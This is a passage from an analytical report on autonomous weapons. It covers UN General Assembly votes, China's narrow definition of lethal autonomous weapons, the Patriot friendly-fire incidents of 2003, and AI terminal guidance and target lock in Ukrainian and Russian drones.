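The General Assembly has voted on Austrian-led resolutions about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show where governments stand when none of them has a veto.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
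| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States joined Russia in opposing these resolutions in 2025 and has not changed its position since. It is the only NATO member to have voted against any of them, though Poland and Turkey abstained in 2025. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026 and has never voted against one.

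Bruun and colleagues think that the change of American administration, rising tensions between states and objections to the wording all probably contributed. The wording alone is a poor explanation for the American vote in 2025. The 2025 resolution looked forward to future negotiations but set up no new meetings, whereas the 2024 text, which the United States supported, had created two days of consultations in New York. The United States also voted with Russia in 2025 against a separate resolution on military AI in general, which did little more than arrange three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. This suggests that the new administration objected to UN involvement as much as to particular rules. The 2026 text went further and called on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations, so an American vote against it is unsurprising.

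### China's narrow definition

China's abstentions fit a position that it has held since 2018, when it told the expert group that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. A position paper that it submitted that April gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a large enough charge, or other means, to kill.
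- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire mission.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once someone has started the weapon, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

If a weapon must meet all five criteria to be banned, hardly any will qualify. The thirty-minute drone is lethal, but its operator can recall it while the link works, it attacks only vehicles that match its stored descriptions, and it does not learn during flight. Even without the radio and the timer, it would not meet the criteria of indiscriminate effect and evolution. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between targets, so the ban would mostly cover weapons that are unlawful anyway. Armies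 also have little reason to want a weapon that they can't stop and that attacks regardless of target.

In a July 2022 working paper, China used much the same characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It also added an "acceptable" category for weapons that may be highly autonomous but are always under human control, can be suspended by humans at any moment, and comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

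On a strict reading, the acceptable category is more demanding than anything in the American directive. A drone that searches for targets beyond radio range doesn't qualify, because nobody can suspend it. But it isn't unacceptable either, because it can distinguish tanks from buses and does not evolve. Many weapons therefore fall between China's two categories, including drones that keep flying when jammed and swarms that divide targets among themselves. The paper doesn't explain how to treat them. Only weapons in the unacceptable category are candidates for prohibition, so China could develop and use everything in between without contradicting itself.

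China has not used its definition to press with any urgency for a ban on learning weapons that escape their operators. In September 2026 it welcomed the expert group's report and asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. This makes it harder to read the narrow definition charitably, as an attempt to get a treaty quickly by starting with weapons that nobody would defend and leaving the difficult ones for later. Still, France's category of forbidden weapons is also close to empty, and Russia has proposed an equally narrow definition. The ban could also become useful as software improves.

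The September elements are awkward for China because they describe a lethal autonomous weapon without mentioning evolution, indiscriminate effect or the impossibility of stopping it. By joining the consensus, China accepted a description that covers the thirty-minute drone. The text is non-binding and leaves room for later views, so China hasn't given up its own criteria, but it will find it harder to argue that a machine must be impossible to stop to count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

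### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writing helps explain why Beijing might want this freedom. Chinese strategists expect warfare to move from an "informationised" stage, in which networks connect forces, to an "intelligentised" one, in which AI is used in everything from intelligence to weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

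*Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study for CNAS, described Chinese military thinkers who expected combat eventually to become too fast for human minds to keep up. Humans would then have to leave many decisions to machines and concentrate on supervision and command. If these thinkers are right, commanders could have the power to suspend a weapon at any moment, as the 2022 paper requires, but would often not know when to use that power.

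The contrast with China's diplomacy is real but easy to exaggerate. Authors who speculate in journals don't set policy, and the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine contains a similar forecast even though American officials promise a human in the loop. Chinese experts have also written at length about unreliable software, poor data and the risk that AI will speed up escalation. Neither the diplomatic papers nor the journal articles would require a human to approve each strike.

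### The summits on responsible military AI

China was for a time more cooperative outside the UN. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary texts on military AI as a whole, including software that only proposes targets. About 60 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the first text at The Hague that February. The hosts had not invited Russia.

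A similar number of countries, again including the United States, endorsed the second text in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not sign. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. Britain, France and Germany were among them, but the United States and China were not, although both had supported the first text three years earlier. The United States also changed its vote in New York over the same period.

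*Pathways to Action*, the REAIM text from A Coruña, is much milder than a treaty. It "invites" states to act "as applicable". Under its terms, decision-support software should not replace human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should take account of matters such as the operator's training and fatigue. The reference to fatigue is more concrete than most diplomatic writing on automation bias. These requests are sensible, and the burden they would impose is very unlikely to explain the American refusal to sign.

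The text also treats escalation as something that happens between governments, which is unusual. It suggests that states exchange information on their policies, hold table-top exercises together and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, to reduce the risk of misunderstanding and unintended escalation. A call between the two governments might help if a drone had just destroyed a nuclear warning radar, when limits on the drone's area or flight time no longer would. The states that endorsed the idea include Britain and France, but not the United States, China or Russia.

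## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The American, NATO, British and French texts all allow a person to supervise a weapon instead of approving each shot. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system already worked roughly this way during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. They fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all nine. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In another incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

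### What the crew does

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, a power supply and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank. In 2003 two soldiers in a van ran each battery's engagements, and a battalion command centre coordinated several batteries. An engagement goes through these steps:

1. The radar detects an object and tracks it.
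2. The system sends out a coded query called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". A friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically.
3. The computer compares the object's flight path and IFF response with stored criteria. It then displays a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
4. The crew or the computer launches an interceptor, which steers itself to the target. The crew can still abort it in flight.

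Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system's mode determines who launches. In semi-automatic mode, a human in the loop launches the missile. In automatic mode, the system launches it and the human is on the loop, with little to do except notice a mistake and stop the launch, because the operator has few points at which to influence the system's decisions.

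Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where misidentification is more likely, so the Army initially instructed units not to use the automatic mode. It changed that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for semi-automatic operation. Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds left the Army with what Hawley considers unwarranted trust in the system.

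### The Tornado

A British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

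The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence. The British inquiry found that a good deal had gone wrong before the symbol appeared:

- Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on models from all over the world, not on those Iraq was known to have, so a descending aircraft could match them.
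- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, although these would have been no help if the Tornado's equipment had no power.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
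- The planners who set the return routes had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time for the decision at less than ten seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the British figure of a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The British summary also describes the crew as launching the missile, so a human may have been in the loop for this shot rather than only on the loop.

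### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day an American aircraft hit a Patriot battery with a real anti-radiation missile. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the battery's radar had locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The F-16 damaged the radar, but no Americans were hurt. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one F-16 pilot as saying, "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us."

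StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, claims that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16's IFF signal. If this unconfirmed account is right, the software avoided a mistake while no crew member was there to prevent it.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone switched it back to ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check a target again before firing.

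On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion command centre labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. With the two reports in agreement, the operators became "increasingly confident". According to the Post, the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

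Hawley describes the order differently. The officer in charge at the centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley also believes that the radar had shown a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18.

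The accounts therefore differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the officer gave an order that he meant as "prepare" but that had the effect of "fire". Interference could also explain why the two batteries' reports matched. If so, the second report was not independent evidence. Better links would probably have helped the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado, but in this case the links spread a mistake and made it more convincing.

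An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's inquiry had found breaches of standard launch procedures.

### Why the crews believed the screen

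The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because systems did not share a common picture of the sky. It thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the crews in Iraq faced nine missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties.

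That imbalance makes even very accurate software unreliable as an alarm. The board estimated that the 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million such observations and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in every 500,000, it would raise four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Almost a third of the alarms would then be false. These error figures are invented, but the real record was not much better, since two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft.

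Crews were badly prepared to spot the system's errors. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let the skills for tracking aircraft "atrophy". Hawley adds that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and that its own board criticised training based on "rote drills". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but developers did not fully fix the problem and training courses did not cover it.

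Hawley had warned about much of this in a 1992 working paper. When he gave a copy to the Army's investigators after the war, one of them told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

### A time budget

How much a supervisor can check depends on simple arithmetic:

**time for a human check = distance ÷ missile speed − interceptor's flight time**

The distance runs from where the radar detects the missile to the last point where interception is still safe. The figures below are assumed round numbers, not Patriot's actual performance.

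| | Detected early | Detected late | Twice as fast, detected early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 75 km | 45 km | 75 km |
| Missile speed | 1.5 km/s | 1.5 km/s | 3 km/s |
| Time to cover the distance | 50 s | 30 s | 25 s |
| Interceptor's flight time | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for a human check | 35 s | 15 s | 10 s |

If the crew needs 5 seconds to read the screen, 5 to repeat the IFF query and 20 to call headquarters and get an answer, the full check takes 30 seconds. That fits only the first case, which allows 35. Leaving time to fire another interceptor if the first one misses takes 15 of those seconds, so the crew would have to skip the call. If five missiles arrive together, the crew has seven seconds for each.

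Doubling the missile's speed cuts the crew's time by more than two-thirds, because the interceptor still needs 15 seconds. Each extra 15 km of warning distance gives the crew ten more seconds against the slower missile. A data link to a radar further forward might therefore help a supervisor more than any instruction to stay alert.

The battery's crew faced a deadline because the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which made waiting look dangerous. They would have had no such deadline if the screen had shown a friendly aircraft.

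### Is a supervisor a real safeguard?

Hawley concludes that people are very poor at supervising such systems. Operators have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then understand an unfamiliar situation almost at once. Major General Michael Vane, who asked him to study the crews, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long before Directive 3000.09, air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined this requirement. In Hawley's experience, officials treated little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to meet it.

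This matters for current rules because Patriot is still in service and the directive exempts supervised missile defences from senior review. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among weapons that can engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

One counterargument is that a slower defence would also have led to deaths. None of the nine Iraqi missiles harmed coalition forces, and commanders had worried that they might carry chemical warheads. Hawley himself accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trust it too little can be overwhelmed.

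After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively made Patriot unusable, because ballistic missiles often arrive before permission does. There were no more missiles to shoot at, so the coalition never found out how the delay would have affected its defences.

The reply is convincing for a salvo of ballistic missiles but much weaker for a single unexplained track on a night when many aircraft were returning. Waiting would still have been risky for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who seemed to be in danger themselves. They would have been more likely to decide correctly if others had already narrowed the criteria to Iraqi weapons or routed aircraft away from the batteries.

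CNA (2018), an American research organisation, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in general. It found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, often when a person made the final decision to fire. It therefore recommends spreading human control across the whole targeting process. This is sensible because early decisions allow more time for thought, but people were also responsible for the poor criteria and routes of 2003, so the extra time helps only if they use it.

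### What changed, and the losses of 2026

Britain decided to check each aircraft's IFF again after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added oversight of decisions to fire, taught crews to question the system's classifications and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. It also upgraded the software. It no longer considered two people in a van sufficient, so it tried out a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level.

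The results were mixed. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too frequent when the Army tested the new software and centre in 2006. A decade later, he wrote that training was not much longer and that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. The Air Force still decided when Patriot batteries could fire.

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. A single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Rogoway (2026) in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also points to a Kuwaiti fighter, although U.S. Central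 Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) had blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounded like a missile battery. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their intrusion had caused the confusion. No official finding appears to be public.

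If the press reports are right, a pilot presumably chose to fire each missile, so the losses provide little evidence about supervising automatic defences. They do suggest that putting a human back in the loop would not by itself have saved the Tornado.

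## Drones and jamming in Ukraine

A drone pilot in Ukraine often has more time to check a target than a Patriot crew does, but jamming can cut the radio link and, with it, the pilot's view of what the drone is about to hit. Russia and Ukraine have therefore fitted drones with software that can finish an attack without the pilot. So far, this has mainly automated the last part of the flight, and people still choose most of the targets. Some people conclude that jamming will eventually force humans out of the decision to strike.

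### How a pilot loses the drone

The most common attack drone in the war is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by its live video. The pilot's commands and the drone's video travel by radio, and a jammer drowns out these signals with noise. In 2024 The Christian Science Monitor reported that jammers, once used to protect only the most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

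Jamming is strongest near the target because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power, then at the drone's receiver:

**jammer's advantage = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²**

If a jammer sits on a tank ten kilometres from the pilot, its signal and the pilot's reach the drone with equal strength at the halfway point. One kilometre from the tank, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger than the pilot's, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times stronger. A radio that hops between frequencies can tolerate more noise, but the final stretch is still the hardest. The pilot can also lose the picture without any jamming, because trees or a ridge may block the drone's video signal when it flies low.

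Satellite links have a similar weakness. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres can turn the antenna away from the satellite. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which relayed the interview, explains how "target lock" deals with a lost link:

1. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it.
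2. The software tracks the marked object and corrects the drone's course.
3. Jamming or a steep dive cuts the link.
4. The software keeps steering towards the marked object until impact.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says his team could not have done so without terminal guidance software.

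If the link fails after the pilot has locked on to a target, nobody can call off the attack. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which found that the range of Ukrainian target-recognition software had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and that it reaches two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 and two kilometres in 72. If the pilot locks on at two kilometres and the link fails at once, an ambulance has over a minute to pull up beside the target. Locking on from further away helps against jamming, but it also means that more time passes between the pilot's decision and the drone's arrival.

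### Choosing a target and searching for one

A drone with target lock is semi-autonomous and one that searches for its own target is autonomous, but some techniques are hard to classify. If smoke hides a marked lorry, the software may have to find it again, and it might pick the wrong one in a column of similar lorries. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes another technique, where the operator guides a drone to the right area and the drone then searches for the target itself. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make errors and might then endanger civilians or friendly troops.

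Software can also influence the choice of target while the pilot's link to the drone still works. A Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces quotes someone praising AI because "you might not even see this target", while the software detects it from a kilometre away and puts a box around it. A pilot who approves a box around something he can't make out has only formally selected the target. This is a small-scale case of automation bias, and no current definition of an autonomous weapon covers it.

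### What Russian drones do on their own

Much of the public evidence about Russian drones comes from Ukrainian specialists who examine the wreckage. They have better access to it than anyone else, but they work for one side in the war.

The evidence for swarms of Lancets is weaker. The Lancet is a loitering munition that Russia first showed in 2019. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy* reports a claim by Yuri Knutov, a Russian military expert who runs an air-defence museum, that Lancets from several launchers can share information and divide tasks. The article offers no independent confirmation.

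The Geran-2 is a long-range attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer suited to image recognition, in an upgraded version. The agency's experts believe the computer allows target recognition and terminal guidance, but its presence alone doesn't show which of these the drone performed.

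Rising hit rates don't necessarily mean that the guidance of Russian drones has improved. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s drone strikes triple in effectiveness, Ukrainian officials warn*, Yasir Atalan of CSIS attributes the increase to larger salvoes, swarming tactics and higher altitudes. Russia reportedly launched 728 Shaheds and decoys on one day in July 2025, and when air defences can't engage every drone, more get through, even if their guidance is simple.

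The V2U, a smaller attack drone, is a stronger example of autonomy. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that captured V2Us lacked the components an operator would need to control them. Observers also saw V2Us select targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings. CSIS considers this a step towards fully autonomous weapons. The missing components are better evidence of autonomy than the drones' behaviour, because observers have to guess why a drone turned towards a particular target.

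### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for the New York Times, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports what Ukrainian officials and outside specialists told the newspaper. They said operators had directed the drone to this station, where software that could recognise propane tanks was to choose the target. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up before it reached the tanks.

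Investigators have three kinds of evidence that Russia uses such drones. They found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of several, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The drones had no antennas for remote control. Most importantly, the investigators say they read unencrypted data that included terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that this data came from drones that had not exploded on impact. The conclusion about the drone of 6 July may therefore rest partly on its similarity to other drones.

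Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) goes further in its headline, although people had chosen the petrol station. If Ukraine has described the software correctly, the drone is better classified as autonomous. A Russian lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous by the American definition. But the chair of the Geneva talks recorded that a weapon's capabilities are what count, and a drone whose software recognises propane tanks could presumably attack them at any station.

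The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the case doesn't show that the software mistook people for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, but he might also have hit a propane tank in the middle of a city and killed more people. Humans made the most important decision, which was to attack a petrol station there at all.

### What Ukrainian drones do on their own

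In 2024 the Ukrainian armed forces bought 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly two million drones the country produced. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, which would mean about a million. There is no public count of how many AI-guided drones it received.

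*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), found that Russia and Ukraine were adding limited functions such as navigation and target lock to their drones, but were not yet fielding drones that ran entirely on AI. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that terminal guidance spread to FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Price is one likely reason, as the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

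The best-known middle-strike drone is the Hornet, built by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, gives its price as around $5,000 and says that it carries a terminal for the satellite internet service Starlink. Accounts of how it selects targets differ:

- Zhluktenko describes an operator who chooses the target over the satellite link and uses target lock in case the link fails. He adds that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop.
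- Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto military targets "as they find them". Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays his remarks to the BBC.

Both accounts can be true if the software finds a vehicle and an operator approves the strike, or if the Hornet has more than one mode. Zhluktenko is closer to the fighting, but he serves in an army that has promised to keep humans in charge.

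Drones with an even longer range mostly need help with navigation. Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), says that the drones navigate without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers their cameras see with stored satellite images. They then switch to autonomous control for the final approach. An oil refinery doesn't move, so a planner can choose it as a target days in advance. A drone sent to attack it can therefore still be semi-autonomous, even if it has no contact with anyone after launch.

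### Claimed hit rates

Published hit rates come from officials, drone makers, and researchers who interviewed soldiers and drone makers. The developers' figure below is from Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises a report by the technology writer David Hambling.

| Who makes the claim | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a forecast |
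| CSIS, from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and makers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Ukrainian developers, 2025 | No figure | 80% |

A unit needs five to ten drones for each hit at a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent, but fewer than 1.5 at 70 to 80 per cent. This roughly agrees with the CSIS finding that one or two drones now often achieve what used to take eight or nine. If the official's 30 to 50 per cent is a better baseline, though, the software only roughly doubles the hit rate.

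The gain probably depends on the pilot's experience. The CSIS study, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, attributes it to removing the need for constant manual control and stable communications. This helps beginners most, especially in heavy jamming. Crews who have tried the software are less impressed than its makers. The commander of Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit, told Hambling that his tests had mixed results, and according to the summary's headline, human pilots remain superior.

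The makers' success rates also depend on which drones they count. Jamming reportedly brings down at least half of FPVs before they reach their targets. Suppose that half of the drones fail before the pilot can mark a target, and that 80 per cent of the rest hit. A maker could truthfully advertise an 80 per cent success rate after lock-on, but the army would get only 40 hits from every 100 launches. The 80 per cent figure also appeared as a forecast before it appeared as a result, so the people quoting it may partly be repeating each other.

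### Does jamming force the human out?

One argument is that jamming will push armies to let software choose targets. When the enemy jams a drone, its pilot can't see to choose a target. An army that insisted on human choice would therefore waste its jammed drones, and would eventually either let the software choose or lose to an army that did.

Jamming is a reason to let a drone choose its own target in only one kind of attack, where the link fails before the drone has found its target and the target may have moved since launch. If the link holds until the last kilometre, the pilot can choose the target and leave the rest to terminal guidance. If the target is fixed, such as a bridge or a refinery, a person can choose it before take-off. Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate flying and homing, but a much weaker reason to automate the choice of target.

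Armies also use fibre-optic cable to keep their drones connected. The drone unrolls a thin cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. These drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), though the National Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but the National Guard, under constant jamming, still chose a technology that keeps the pilot in control until impact.

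Crews use relays and satellites to control drones beyond the reach of a cable. The 422nd regiment, which Farrell visited, pairs two of its attack drones with reconnaissance aircraft that spot targets and relay the radio signal. Pilots control its larger Zozulia drones through satellite internet and can sit anywhere in Ukraine. One crew member said that the new drones "don't lose signal", though the pilot's control then depends on whoever runs the satellites.

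Ukraine and Russia both still rely on people to control their drones, Major Ben Schiff said in August 2026, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. Schiff is a US Army officer who manages the data network for NATO's planned defences on its eastern flank. He said some systems briefly operate autonomously, but operators on the ground do most of the flying. His view is compatible with the strike in Zaporizhzhia a month earlier, which investigators described as experimental.

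Schiff nevertheless wants to automate more of the flying, because of pilot numbers rather than jamming. No army has a million pilots, he said, so none can fly a million drones at once. He describes a system in which "the humans are deciding what the drone does" without necessarily piloting it, as quoted in TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics also argues that autonomy lets one operator control more drones, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

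Cables and satellites don't ease the shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs one. If an army instead gives each pilot ten drones, the pilot has a tenth of the time to look at each target. The human role may therefore be shrinking, as the thesis about jamming holds, but more because of the shortage of pilots than because of jamming.

### Promises and practice

The strictest sentence in Russia's 2025 submission to the UN calls for intervention by an operator or "upper-level control system", while the loosest accepts limits on area and type of target as other means of control. If the Ukrainian analysis is correct, a V2U without a control link does not allow that intervention, but a drone that attacks only propane tanks at one petrol station arguably has limits of both kinds.

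According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine's official position is that it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but this can't be literally true, because the country's defence ministry advertises autonomous final approaches. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reports, more plausibly, that the rules effectively forbid AI from making the final decision to strike.

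Soldiers and manufacturers support the official position. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment says his unit's drones can lock on and steer themselves over the last metres, but the unit uses no drones that choose and strike targets without an operator. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor drone, says people will continue to make the final decision on targets. These statements are consistent, but all come from people with a stake in the answer.

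Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, contradicts them. He told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces tested ten quadcopters with a "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. He said the drones flew to a set area, searched it with AI and attacked whatever they found, with no video or control link. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", he said. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and nobody has released footage.

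The inspection is weak evidence, because artillery or another drone could have killed the same soldiers in such a heavily contested area. But Kokhanovskyy's account is specific, and it would be an odd story to invent in a country that prohibits the practice. According to 24 Kanal, the rules kept the test from being repeated.

### What a single strike reveals

A video of a drone hitting a lorry shows little about the human role. The pilot may have picked the lorry himself or approved a target that the software had marked. He may have had a working link and a chance to abort, or he may have lost the video feed.

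Wreckage can show that a drone had no receiver, which means nobody could have stopped it, and readable code can show which objects its software recognises. But neither reveals what an officer ordered before launch, such as whether someone was told to load a picture of the specific vehicle attacked. The operator's logs or video might, if the drone produced any, but the army that launched it keeps them. Small Wars Journal warns that the lack of such records makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

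The available wreckage is unrepresentative because a drone that works destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. Investigators learn most from drones that crashed without exploding, so estimates based on these of how often the software fails, or how often it chooses the target, would be unreliable.

### Unmanned forces and the technology in late 2026

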